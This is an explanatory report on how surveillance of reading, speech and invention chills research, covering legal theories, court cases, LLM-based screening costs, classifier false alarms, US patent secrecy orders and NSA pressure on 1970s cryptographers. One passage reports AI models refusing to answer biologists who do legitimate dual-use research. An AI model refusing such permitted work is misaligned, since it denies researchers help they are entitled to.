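# Machine surveillance of reading, speech and invention, and its effect on independent research

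## How monitoring can slow research

Machine surveillance of research is the use of software to collect and assess what people look up, write, propose or invent. Governments use it to look for security threats, funders to check what they pay for, and AI companies to spot customers who may want to build a weapon. Critics say that society loses some of the research that is monitored. People who fear being watched or punished may give up lawful reading, speech or research, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Self-censorship is narrower and means leaving out or changing one's own words or topics without being ordered to.

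A case from outside research shows how surveillance can lead to self-restraint. On August 7, 2020, dozens of New York police officers surrounded the apartment of Derrick Ingram, a 28-year-old Black Lives Matter activist. They said they had a warrant, supposedly over his use of a megaphone at a protest months earlier. Video of the standoff shows officers looking through a facial identification report that includes a photo from Ingram's public Instagram account. The police later confirmed that they had used facial recognition but gave no details. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney infers that the photo helped them locate Ingram in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the opening of his book *Chilling Effects*. Ingram escaped arrest that day, and the charges against him were later dismissed. He still toned down his campaigning, withdrew from social events and declined what he called a dream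 job.

### From collection to a change of course

The monitoring of research follows the same steps. Someone collects material, such as search logs, drafts, grant proposals, patent applications or questions typed to a chatbot. The monitor then ties the material to a person. Connecting an anonymous social media account to a shop once, for a discount, may be enough to identify its owner, as the journalist James Ball notes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026). Next, a human reviewer or a classifier (a program that sorts text or other data into categories such as allowed and suspicious) judges the content. The monitor then acts on the result by refusing an answer, withdrawing a grant, sending an officer, or perhaps only keeping a file.

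The last step affects people whom the monitor may never have flagged. Colleagues hear what happened to someone, guess at the rule behind it, and choose another topic. This could be the largest loss to research, because far more people can hear about a case than be involved in one, but it leaves the fewest records. A secret monitoring program can still lead to a refusal or an arrest, but it cannot frighten anyone away from a topic until people learn about it.

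Watching, blocking and punishing affect research in different ways. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) concerned watching. Army intelligence had gathered information on lawful political activity, and the people who sued complained of no further action against them. The opinion also discussed two earlier disputes. In one, the government required people to send the Post Office a written request before it would deliver certain political literature, which made that literature harder to read. In the other, teachers had lost their jobs, or risked losing them, over their political acts and associations. Blocking withholds information from people whether or not they are afraid, while punishment falls on a particular person and frightens others. Watching alone can slow research only if people expect consequences. A drop in research output behind an internet filter is therefore no evidence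 that surveillance frightens scientists, because blocking could reduce output by itself.

The effect of monitoring also depends on what is monitored. Reading comes earliest, often before the reader has an opinion to defend. Speech includes drafts, emails and grant proposals as well as papers and lectures. Governments learn of inventions through patent applications, and a US secrecy order can then withhold the patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the application. Academic freedom traditionally protects what scholars publish, but Anil Kalhan argues in *Privacy, Surveillance, and Academic Freedom* that it needs to cover the earlier stages too. Scholars test tentative ideas in notes and correspondence that they expect to stay among a few colleagues, he says. He also observes that universities have elaborate rules for the privacy of student records, but few seem to have anything comparable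 for faculty.

### Why people hold back

The standard legal account of the chilling effect comes from *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978), which treats it as a kind of deterrence. Laws are vague, courts make mistakes, and defending a case costs money even for the side that wins. A rational person who knows that her conduct is lawful must still allow for the chance that a court will find otherwise. The punishments Schauer lists range from prison and fines to the loss of a government benefit, which would include a research grant. He distinguished this deterrence of lawful conduct from the benign deterrence of conduct that the law is meant to stop.

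Schauer called his theory a branch of decision theory, and a line of arithmetic shows how it might work for a researcher. Let *B* be what a project is worth to her, *p* the chance of a mistaken punishment, *L* the loss if it comes, and *C* the trouble she expects from having to explain herself. She goes ahead only if

*B* > *p* × *L* + *C*.

Suppose a project is worth 10 units to a researcher, and she sees a 2% chance of a punishment that would lose her 1,000. Her expected loss is 20 units, even without counting the effort of explaining herself, so she drops the project although she would probably not have been punished. Her calculation leaves out the project's value to other people. Monitoring raises the chance of punishment because people under observation are more likely to be accused, rightly or wrongly. Clear rules and quick, inexpensive ways to contest mistakes should reduce this effect.

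Neil Richards, another law professor, starts earlier, before anyone has said anything a court could judge. In *The Dangers of Surveillance*, Richards (2013) defends what he calls intellectual privacy, a protection for thinking, reading and talking in confidence while people make up their minds. He argues that free citizens ought to be able to form beliefs without the state watching. He also claims that surveillance changes behaviour because it "inclines us to the mainstream and the boring". He supports this claim with Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know when the warden is looking, George Orwell's writing, and social scientists' accounts of communist states and modern data collection. This material is suggestive, but it is rather thin evidence for how much science a society loses. His second argument, which does not depend on people being afraid, is that whoever holds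 records of other people's reading gains power over them and can use it for blackmail, discrimination or selective prosecution.

Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, disputes the psychology behind Schauer's account. Experiments show that people often do not weigh costs and benefits as that account assumes, and many do not know the law well enough to try. He cites a review of criminology that rated the effects of deterrence "modest to negligible". In his own theory, people who are unsure how to behave look for the social norm and follow it. Sometimes they fall silent, but more often they keep talking and say what seems acceptable. Margot Kaminski and Shane Witnov had already applied social psychology to the question in *The Conforming Effect* (2015). Penney also predicts that more personal threats chill more, so a letter addressed to someone by name should have a stronger effect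 than a statute. He accepts that where abuse is the norm, conformity means more abuse.

Most of the evidence against deterrence concerns crime, though, and a burglar may not know the sentence for burglary. A virologist whose workplace has a safety committee tends to know the rules she works under, so Schauer's calculation may describe her better. An investigator would also need to look for different effects under each theory. If Schauer is right, frightened researchers abandon projects and publish less. But they could publish just as many papers if Penney is right, while moving towards subjects that funders and colleagues consider safe, and counting papers would not reveal that change.

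### The sceptics and the courts

Several legal scholars doubt that surveillance has much effect on thought or speech. David Sklansky of Stanford sees "little empirical support" for the idea that it stunts independent thought. He thinks everyday behavior suggests otherwise, since people share personal details online, employees keep writing emails that their employers can read, and the generation that grew up under digital observation seems, if anything, more expressive than its parents. Eric Posner of the University of Chicago asked whether Americans had become less politically active during the twelve years in which the surveillance state expanded, and said that all the evidence suggested the opposite. Leslie Kendrick of the University of Virginia called the evidence for chilling effects "flimsy" and asked for better research.

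Penney collected these objections in *(Mis)conceptions About the Impact of Surveillance*, a post for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. He replies that Posner and Sklansky look for an Orwellian collapse of public debate and dismiss smaller effects when they don't find one. That seems fair, since public debate can grow every year even as a few thousand people start avoiding one subject. But a claim that the effect is always too subtle to see is hard to refute, and Penney concedes that self-censorship is difficult to measure because a researcher has to show what people would have said if nobody had been watching.

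Surveys mostly fail that test. After newspapers revealed in 2018 that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of more than 87 million Facebook users, researchers questioned over 2,200 American social media users. Penney reports that 42% said the scandal had changed their behaviour on Facebook, and 25% said they censored their posts. These are self-reports collected soon after a scandal, with no unaffected group for comparison. Records of what people did are better evidence, and Penney (2016) used Wikipedia's traffic around the 2013 disclosures of US government surveillance. By 2022 Penney thought that such studies had settled whether chilling effects exist. How large the effects are and how long they last are separate questions, and the general theories give no figure for research.

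US judges have also considered whether a chill is an injury that entitles someone to sue. The Army built the system at issue in *Laird* after the riots of 1967, when President Johnson sent federal troops to Detroit. Agents clipped newspapers, attended public meetings and noted who spoke. Their reports went into a computer data bank at Fort Holabird in Maryland. The plaintiffs said that the mere existence of the system discouraged them from using their right to free speech. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that they could not sue, because allegations of a "subjective 'chill'" could not stand in for a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. The majority said that in the earlier cases the plaintiffs relied on, the government had ordered, forbidden or required something of the people who complained, while here it had only gathered information.

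The plaintiffs' own lawyer weakened their case against the Army when he told the trial judge that his clients were not cowed or chilled, and that they spoke for millions of Americans less courageous than themselves. A majority of the justices replied that nobody may sue over an injury done to others. Fear of surveillance is hard to prove in court because people bold enough to sue the Army are poor evidence of it, and people it has silenced are unlikely to sue. The majority did not find surveillance harmless, and it expressly took no view on whether the Army's program was proper. Congress had more effect than the courts. Its members grew concerned and held hearings, and the Army cut the program back and destroyed the data bank, except for one copy it kept for the litigation.

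The Court has not been consistent since. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) it rejected a suit by lawyers and journalists who had stopped discussing confidential matters by phone and email for fear of interception, because they could not show that the government was listening, which the government does not disclose. Yet in *Meese v. Keene* (1987) it heard the case of a man who wanted to show foreign films that the Justice Department had labelled political propaganda, because he could point to likely damage to his career. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) it struck down a California rule that made charities report their large donors to the state, and the dissenters objected that the majority had asked for no proof that any donor was deterred. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, concludes from this record that justices invoke the concept when it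 suits the result they want. Even so, the outcome for researchers is fairly predictable. A researcher who loses a post or a grant has an injury to show a federal court, but one who has only changed topic because someone may be reading her files probably does not.

### What language models change

Until recently the cost of labour limited every system of this kind. At the time of *Laird*, Army intelligence had about 1,000 agents in its field offices, and they spent 94% of their time on other duties. The remaining time was equivalent to at most 60 people working full time for the whole United States, mostly on newspapers and open meetings. Computers later made it cheap to collect far more than anyone could read. According to Ball, who worked on the reporting of Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the National Security Agency, the agency wanted to "collect it all" but could not analyse all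 it had. When Congress asked for successes, the agency's system could be credited with catching one donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. Ball adds that London is full of cameras and hardly anyone watches the recordings.

Language models remove much of that limit, because they can read a text and answer a question about its meaning. Suppose that arXiv, the server where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before journals review them, takes in 42,000 papers in a month. A paper might run to 15,000 tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure and price text, or roughly 11,000 words. The month's papers then come to

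42,000 × 15,000 = 630 million tokens.

A person reading 250 words a minute needs about 45 minutes for each paper, so reading the whole month's intake would take some 200 people working full time. At $1 per million tokens, having a model read all of the month's papers once costs $630. At $10 per million, it costs $6,300, about what one analyst might earn in the month. These papers are public and their authors want readers, but it would cost the same to read grant proposals, private drafts or chatbot conversations of equal total length. Anyone who already holds such a collection can therefore afford to have all of it read.

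Software that can cheaply interpret text also weakens an old defence of machine surveillance. In 2005 the federal judge Richard Posner, whom Richards quotes as an influential thinker, wrote that collection by computer cannot invade privacy, since "a computer is not a sentient being". He argued that the computer searches for names, addresses and phone numbers, and that this sifting keeps most private data away from any human officer. This has some force, because people lose less when no official reads their messages. But the argument fits a program that only matches phone numbers. When software also assesses what a scientist's draft means, and the result determines whether she keeps an account or a grant, she has reason to object, whether or not the software is sentient.

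In July 2026 Penney, a fellow at the Toronto research group Citizen Lab, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier took the worry further in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, an essay in The Guardian. They write that surveillance, personalization, uncertainty and authority each strengthen a chilling effect, and that the effects add up. AI can now combine all four continuously, they argue, because it can analyze the content of communications, which used to require human analysts. Their example is Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, a camera system recognized his face at a major intersection, and a nearby billboard displayed his name and citizen number with a notice that he was untrustworthy.

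Schneier and Penney expect dissent, creativity and innovation to become rarer under such systems, and they call for bans on facial recognition and limits on collecting and retaining data. They argue mainly from history. Same-sex relationships and marijuana became acceptable because some people tried them while they were still illegal, and others saw that no disaster followed. Perfect enforcement would have prevented those early attempts. The chilling effect usually refers to people avoiding lawful conduct, but this argument also covers illegal conduct. It applies to research only by analogy, to ideas that seem disreputable before they seem right. The essay is a forecast and does not measure lost invention. Schneier and Penney consider the technology too new to have real precursors.

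### Rare targets and false alarms

A machine that can read everything still has to judge what it reads, and here the numbers work against it when the people it looks for are rare. Suppose that an AI company has a million users, of whom ten are malicious. The base rate, the share of users who are in fact what the monitor is looking for, is one in 100,000. Suppose also that the company's classifier catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It will flag 9.9 malicious users on average, practically all ten. It will also flag 1% of 999,990 harmless people, which is about 10,000 false positives. The chance that a flagged user is malicious is therefore

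9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.1%,

or one in a thousand, from a classifier that most people would call 99% accurate. For even half of its flags to be right, it would have to flag wrongly only one harmless user in 100,000. A second check with the same error rates would cut the false positives to about 100, provided that its mistakes were independent of the first one's. They seldom would be, because whatever made a question look dangerous to one reader is likely to make it look dangerous to the next.

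Whether a thousand false alarms for each real one is too many depends on what the company does with them. If a member of staff spends five minutes on each flag, reviewing them all takes about 830 hours, or five people for a month. That is little work for finding ten people who may be planning mass murder, and it is the best argument for screening on this scale. But if a flag automatically closes the account, or is sent to an employer or a funder, the screening harms 10,000 people who posed no threat.

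The errors also fall unevenly. Dual-use research, whose results could be used for good or harm, produces questions that look much like an attacker's, and some of the biologists whom AI models refuse to answer are asking because they do this kind of research. Suppose that 5,000 of the million users study dangerous pathogens, and that the classifier flags 40% of them, or 2,000 people. The company could still honestly publish a false positive rate of 1% across all users.

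## Secrecy orders on US patent applications

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every application for inventions whose disclosure might harm national security, and a few applications receive secrecy orders. Examiners were screening hundreds of thousands of applications this way long before software could read them. The screening alone does not burden the inventor, but a secrecy order bars disclosure of the invention.

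The government claims the power to withhold patents because they can reveal how to make weapons. In exchange for a temporary monopoly, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. Congress let the patent office withhold patents on such inventions during the First World War and again from July 1940. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) recounts that by 1951 the United States was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan, which would have ended the wartime rules and released the inventions still held under them. Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act that year and extended the power into peacetime.

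### From application to order

Two unions that sued the government in 2025 said that 25 of the patent office's nearly 9,000 examiners do the first screening alongside their ordinary work, spending little more than two minutes on each application (IPWatchdog, *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*). These examiners decide only whether a defence agency should look at an invention, not whether it is dangerous.

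The applications they pick out go to the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), which passes them to the armed services and other defence agencies and collects their recommendations. The Department of Energy also reviews applications. If any one reviewer recommends secrecy, the Commissioner for Patents must issue the order, according to DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews*. The mildest kind of order lets the inventor file in certain other countries and use the technical data, as long as this involves no illegal export. A stricter kind requires the application to be handled like any other classified document. A general order covers the remaining cases, including those from agencies outside the Pentagon.

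From then on, the inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention must keep it secret. Breaking the order can be punished with a fine, up to two years in prison and the loss of the patent. The patent office continues examining the application until the invention qualifies for a patent, then stops. The order lasts a year, but the agency that requested it can renew it any number of times. The Federation of American Scientists (2017), a non-profit that tracks government secrecy, notes that most orders are renewed year after year.

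An inventor can ask USPTO to lift the order and, if that fails, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. USPTO forwards the request to the defence agency concerned, and the inventor may have to argue without knowing the agency's concerns. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025), USPTO expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to modify one or allow some disclosure, with more than 6,000 orders in force. The low number is hard to interpret because many of the people under orders work for the government or its contractors and may not want to object.

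The Act also provides for compensation. Once the office finds that an invention would qualify for a patent, the inventor can claim damages from the agency that asked for the order, and can sue if the agency refuses. Or she can wait until the order ends and the patent issues, then sue without first claiming from the agency. Either way, she has to show what she would have earned if the order had not kept her from selling the invention. In a 1980 report, a committee of the House of Representatives called this right "more illusory than real".

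### How many orders, and on whom

Most orders cover inventions that the government made or paid for, so their inventors could expect secrecy. The "John Doe" orders described by the Federation of American Scientists (2013) matter most for independent research, because they apply to private inventors who worked without government support and whose inventions the government does not own.

*Invention Secrecy Activity*, by Aftergood, compiles the patent office's annual figures through fiscal 2024, which ended that September with 6,471 orders in force. The fiscal 2025 figures here come from two unofficial sources. *Your patent sucks*, a recorded discussion, gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 new John Doe orders. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an online article evidently updated since then, gives the same total, with 102 new orders and 30 lifted. That total fits the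 official series, since 6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543, but only the recording gives a figure for John Doe orders.

| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Lifted | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 (unofficial) | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

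The jump in 2024 came mainly from the Navy, with 168 new orders, and the Air Force, with 113. John Doe orders follow no obvious pattern. They made up 43 of the 85 new orders in fiscal 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018), and none of the 356 in fiscal 2024.

The unions estimated that about 50 of 600,000 applications a year are affected, or one in 12,000. They had a reason to choose a low figure, because the White House had ended their bargaining rights on the ground that examiners do national security work, and they wanted to show that such work is a tiny part of the job. The acting commissioner for patents replied that examiners do protect national security, because patents contribute to the country's economic security (Robertson, 2025, *US patent head defends examiner 'national security' designation*). The judge put the case on hold in December 2025.

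Fifty orders a year is about right for 2020 and 2021 but too low for later years. In testimony to Congress, the USPTO (2026) counted about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2% more than the year before. On that basis the share under new orders was

102 ÷ 475,000 ≈ 0.02%,

or one in 4,700. For fiscal 2024 it was about one in 1,300. John Doe orders reached only about one application in 26,000 in 2025, if the figure of 18 is correct.

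Public descriptions of the screening mention examiners and reviewers but no classifier. DTSA describes its web-based system for the applications as case management, used to send files to reviewers and collect their answers. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2025) reported that examiners use AI tools to help assess whether inventions are patentable, which is a separate task from secrecy screening. Once an order is in place, staff delete the application from the office's electronic image files and keep it on paper, according to USPTO's *Handling of Applications under Secrecy Order and/or Bearing National Security Markings*.

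The patent office could afford to automate its first screening of applications. A language model could read a year's applications for about $7,000, assuming 15,000 tokens per application, or about 7 billion in total, and a price of $1 per million tokens. Examiners spending two minutes on each application would need almost 16,000 hours. But if the model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless applications, defence reviewers would have to check about 4,750 of them a year while looking for the hundred or so applications that now end in a secrecy order.

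### The wartime orders and later invention

During the Second World War, officials ordered about one patent application in 25 into secrecy. The procedure was much the same as today's, except that inventors could not appeal. Reviewers from four agencies read the applications that examiners sent them. One vote was enough to impose an order, but all four agencies had to agree to lift it early. On November 30, 1945, the government cancelled nearly all the orders. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

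That sudden end gave economists a natural experiment, a real event that affects some people and not others, so that the two groups can be compared. Gross (2022), at Duke University, used it in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* to estimate the orders' effects. Army records list 11,182 orders up to June 1945. Gross identified 8,475 of the applications in the archives of three wartime agencies, and 6,353 of these had become patents by 1979. He left out the atomic bomb project's patents, which stayed secret long after the war. As a comparison group, he used 13,131 patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy and cleared. His estimates are probably a little too small, because he could not trace every order and so counted some secret patents as open.

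Secrecy orders were especially common in a few fields. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, officials had imposed secrecy on 45% in cryptography, 38% in radar and 29% in synthetic resins and rubber. An average across all inventors is therefore a poor guide to the risk in such fields.

To study later patenting, Gross took firms and other patent owners that had patented before 1940 and had received at least one order. His method is a variant of difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Here the orders had affected everyone, but some much more than others. In simplified form, he estimated

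chance of patenting in a field in period *t* = the firm's usual level + the general level in period *t* + *β*ₜ × *s*,

where *s* is the share of the firm's wartime applications in that field that officials ordered secret. He found a *β* of −0.27 for 1946–1950, −0.30 for 1951–1955 and −0.25 for 1956–1960. A firm whose wartime applications in a field had all gone into secrecy was therefore 27 percentage points less likely to file even one patent there in the first five years after the war than a firm that had lost almost none. The gap was nearly as wide in the late 1950s.

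Small firms (those with fewer than 20 prewar patents) reacted most strongly. Their gap was 67 points just after the war and still 40 points in the late 1950s. Gross found no detectable effect among contractors of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that commissioned much of the wartime research, perhaps because the government bought what these firms could not sell elsewhere. Some firms stopped patenting altogether. Across all fields, the estimated drop in the chance of filing any patent was 27 points for 1946–1950 and 36 points for 1951–1955. For firms that had worked in a single field before the war, the drop was 85 points in the early 1950s.

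Firms that stop patenting can keep inventing and hold the results as trade secrets. Gross leans towards a real drop in research, because large firms would have responded more if only legal strategy had changed, but this evidence is indirect. The measure *s* also has a weakness, since a firm that filed one application in a field during the war and had it ordered secret scores 100%, while a firm that filed fifty and had one ordered secret scores 2%. Firms with a single application may already have been leaving the field, which could explain part of the estimated effect. The comparison also can't detect a chilling effect on firms that merely heard about the orders, because every firm in it had received one.

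Gross then tested whether the orders had held up other people's inventions by counting how often later patents cited the secret ones. Reviewers had chosen important inventions, and patents with an order collected more than one and a half times as many citations as the typical patent of the same class and year, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. He instead compared patents kept secret for a long time with those kept secret briefly. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 came out within months.

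Among patents whose owners were not OSRD contractors, secret ones filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to receive any citation by 1979 than patents of the same class and year that reviewers had cleared. For applications from 1945, the secret ones were about 6 points more likely to be cited. The difference of 13 points, against an average citation rate of 86%, is Gross's estimate of the effect of longer secrecy. He found no such effect among OSRD contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions, or in the full sample. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years later, and the gap then faded. He interprets this as the loss of a generation of follow-on inventions, not a permanent loss of knowledge. The patent office printed citations only from February 1947, so he could not use them to count the earliest follow-on work.

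Gross studied commercial use at only one company, Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, with the most patents and the most secrecy orders. He searched five editions of its product catalogue, from 1938 to 1955–56, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that had never come up for secrecy review appeared in the catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 the difference was no longer significant. Customers may not have lost much if another firm sold a product that did the same job.

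The orders also seem to have kept the technology out of public view. Gross took 1,143 new word stems from the titles of wartime patents and traced them through the text of patents that were never secret and books Google has scanned. Until 1945, words from secret patents spread no differently from words in open ones. Then use of the words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least a decade. Words from patents that reviewers had considered and cleared showed no such jump. Other wartime rules on classified work were also in force, so the patent office's orders may not explain the whole effect. A word's absence from print also does not prove that foreign spies were unaware of the invention.

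The total loss to the country is unclear. The technologies with the highest rates of secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war. Gross suggests from this that the overall damage may have been limited, but he had no clean comparison to test it.

### Secret criteria

Gross's results partly support the security case, since an order can prevent a weapon design from being published and the government uses the power sparingly in peacetime. But private inventors cannot find out what the government is looking for. The last readable list of sensitive subjects dates from 1971. It includes solar photovoltaic generators, inflatable boats, and any weapons system with components that would bring about "a unique result or results". The government released the 2009 list with everything blacked out except broad headings such as "Vehicles" and "Power Supply".

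The usual defence of such redactions is that an adversary can combine harmless-looking details to discover a weakness. This is reasonable for a detailed list, from which foreign governments could learn what the Pentagon is worried about, but less convincing for general topics. Nestor points out that Britain released its 2008 list almost complete, including entries such as "amphibious equipment", although the two countries cooperate on patent secrecy and their lists are probably similar.

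Inventors may also think a secrecy order is needed when the government does not. The plaintiff in *Farag v. DTRA* (2007) had applied for a patent on a cheap way to enrich uranium, which he said could also be used to make bombs, and had asked for a secrecy order himself. The Defense and Energy departments refused, so he sued to force them to seek one. The court called the danger from someone reading his application "too remote and generalized".

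Under Schauer's theory, a vague rule that carries a prison sentence should deter people from lawful work. The secrecy rule probably deters few private inventors today, because few know it exists. Nestor says even patent lawyers know little about secrecy orders. The orders instead harm a handful of people who get no warning, and Gross's figures suggest that small firms are the least able to withstand that harm.

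Academic scientists can easily avoid secrecy orders by publishing before they apply for a patent. The director of the National Security Agency said so in 1979, after the dispute over the previous year's orders on cryptographic inventions. US law gives inventors a year to file after they publish, and since 2013 it has treated disclosures abroad more leniently. But many other countries allow little or no such delay, so a small company that wants foreign patents has to file before disclosing its invention. The House committee complained in 1980 that the system made private inventors choose between giving up ownership of their ideas and risking confiscation. The system also doesn't prevent a dangerous invention from appearing in a journal before a patent examiner sees it.

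A secrecy order is a prior restraint, a legal bar on speech or publication imposed in advance. American courts presume such bars are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the government's own classified history of the Vietnam War, whereas a John Doe order covers a private inventor's information, which never belonged to the government. Nestor thinks the Invention Secrecy Act as a whole may survive a challenge, but that some private inventors could have a good case against its use on them.

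Inventors have difficulty getting a court to hear a free speech challenge to a secrecy order. In *Damnjanovic v. U.S. Department of the Air Force* (2015), the inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles complained that an order had forbidden them to talk even to potential customers. The Air Force answered that it had already lifted the order, and the court agreed that a past restriction gave them no standing to seek a ruling on free speech. If an inventor sues while the order is in force, the government can invoke state secrets to keep evidence out or have the case dismissed. Nestor proposes letting inventors bring the free speech claim after the order ends, and publishing enough of the list to warn them before they apply for a patent.

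## The US government and academic cryptography

The 1978 secrecy orders on cryptographic inventions were part of a wider dispute over a field in which the US government had long worked almost alone. The National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects American ones, employed most of the country's experts on codes. When university researchers began to publish on cryptography, officials tried to restrict their work through patent secrecy, control of grants, review of papers and export law.

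*New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford, alarmed the NSA. Until then, two people who wanted to write in code had to share a secret key in advance, often by courier. Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens. In a small example of their method, Alice and Bob openly choose the numbers 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵ and sends back 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power 6, and Bob raises 8 to the power 15. Each divides the result by 23 and gets the remainder 2, which is their shared key. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out the key from the messages. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt such systems and that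 it could no longer read their communications.

### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium where Hellman's group would present more. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution under the arms export law, which covered encryption. He gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director that summer, denied that it had tried to suppress scholarship and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

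Hellman had already asked the agency which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, the university's lawyer concluded that publishing was legal, though he could not rule out a prosecution under the export law. He told Hellman that Stanford would defend him, but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. He also advised against letting the graduate students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig present their own work, since a long court case would hurt a young researcher more than a tenured professor. The students at first wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families, they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers.

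The government took no action. At MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had offered to post a report on their public-key system, RSA, to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. They received 7,000 requests, and the university held back the copies for some months while its lawyers considered the risk. The letter changed who spoke at a conference and delayed a mailing, but the results still came out. Schauer's account of deterrence fits the episode well, because the law was vague and the penalty severe. Stanford's promise of a legal defence reduced what Hellman stood to lose, and a researcher without such an employer might have withdrawn the paper.

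The secrecy orders had more force. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. Six months later he received a secrecy order, which gave no reason and did not mention a way to appeal.

Carl Nicolai and his partners received an order the same month for the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for radios and telephones that cost about $100. They had declined the NSA's offers of research contracts and then consulting work, Time reported. The agency was divided over the device. Two of its directorates saw no need for secrecy, and one senior official noted that Nicolai had used well-known techniques. Inman chose to "err on the side of national security", according to an internal NSA history quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography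 in the 1970s* (2021).

Both sets of inventors protested, and newspapers covered the story. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. A reader of the same blog worked out that Nicolai's group had little time left to claim the date of its first patent application in other countries, which inventors must do within a year. Publicity seems to have freed these two inventions, but it is little help to inventors whose work doesn't interest newspapers.

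### Review before publication

Inman wanted to know why academics cared about encryption. As he saw it, only governments and drug dealers had been buying it. He went to Berkeley and Stanford, where researchers told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government would not provide the means.

He still thought that open publication was dangerous. It could help foreign governments strengthen their codes and could expose American ones, which the United States could not quickly replace. Wallerstein writes that in 1982 some machines in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030. A published discovery could therefore make equipment unsafe decades before its planned retirement. This is the government's best argument, though it applies equally to discoveries at Stanford and in foreign laboratories. Wallerstein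 also gives a reason for openness, which is that too much secrecy could leave businesses without the strong encryption they needed against fraud and sabotage.

An internal panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask researchers and companies to cooperate voluntarily. He first sought a law like the one on atomic secrets. The bill made no progress because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration worried about academic freedom.

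The American Council on Education then set up a study group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 they proposed that authors send their manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would suggest changes, deletions or a delay, and explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors could also ignore the advice or decline to take part. Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory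 review.

By 1982 the NSA had read about 46 papers. It objected to two (4%) and settled both cases with the authors. The field then had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so the scheme covered a good part of it with little apparent harm. But these figures include only papers that people wrote and chose to submit, so they don't measure self-censorship, which nobody seems to have looked for. The NSA was dissatisfied too, because a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. The scheme lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

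The NSA had more leverage over grants. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's basic research, let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals, but it would not accept objections without reasons. In 1980 Inman wrote that publishing the results of new projects by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and suggested that they discuss funding with the NSA instead. Adleman protested because he feared that the NSA would classify his work. The NSF funded both projects. Its terms for Adleman required him to submit any result that might need classification and wait up to 60 days before publishing it. MIT rejected the same terms for Rivest and negotiated others, and he got his grant more than a year after Inman's letter.

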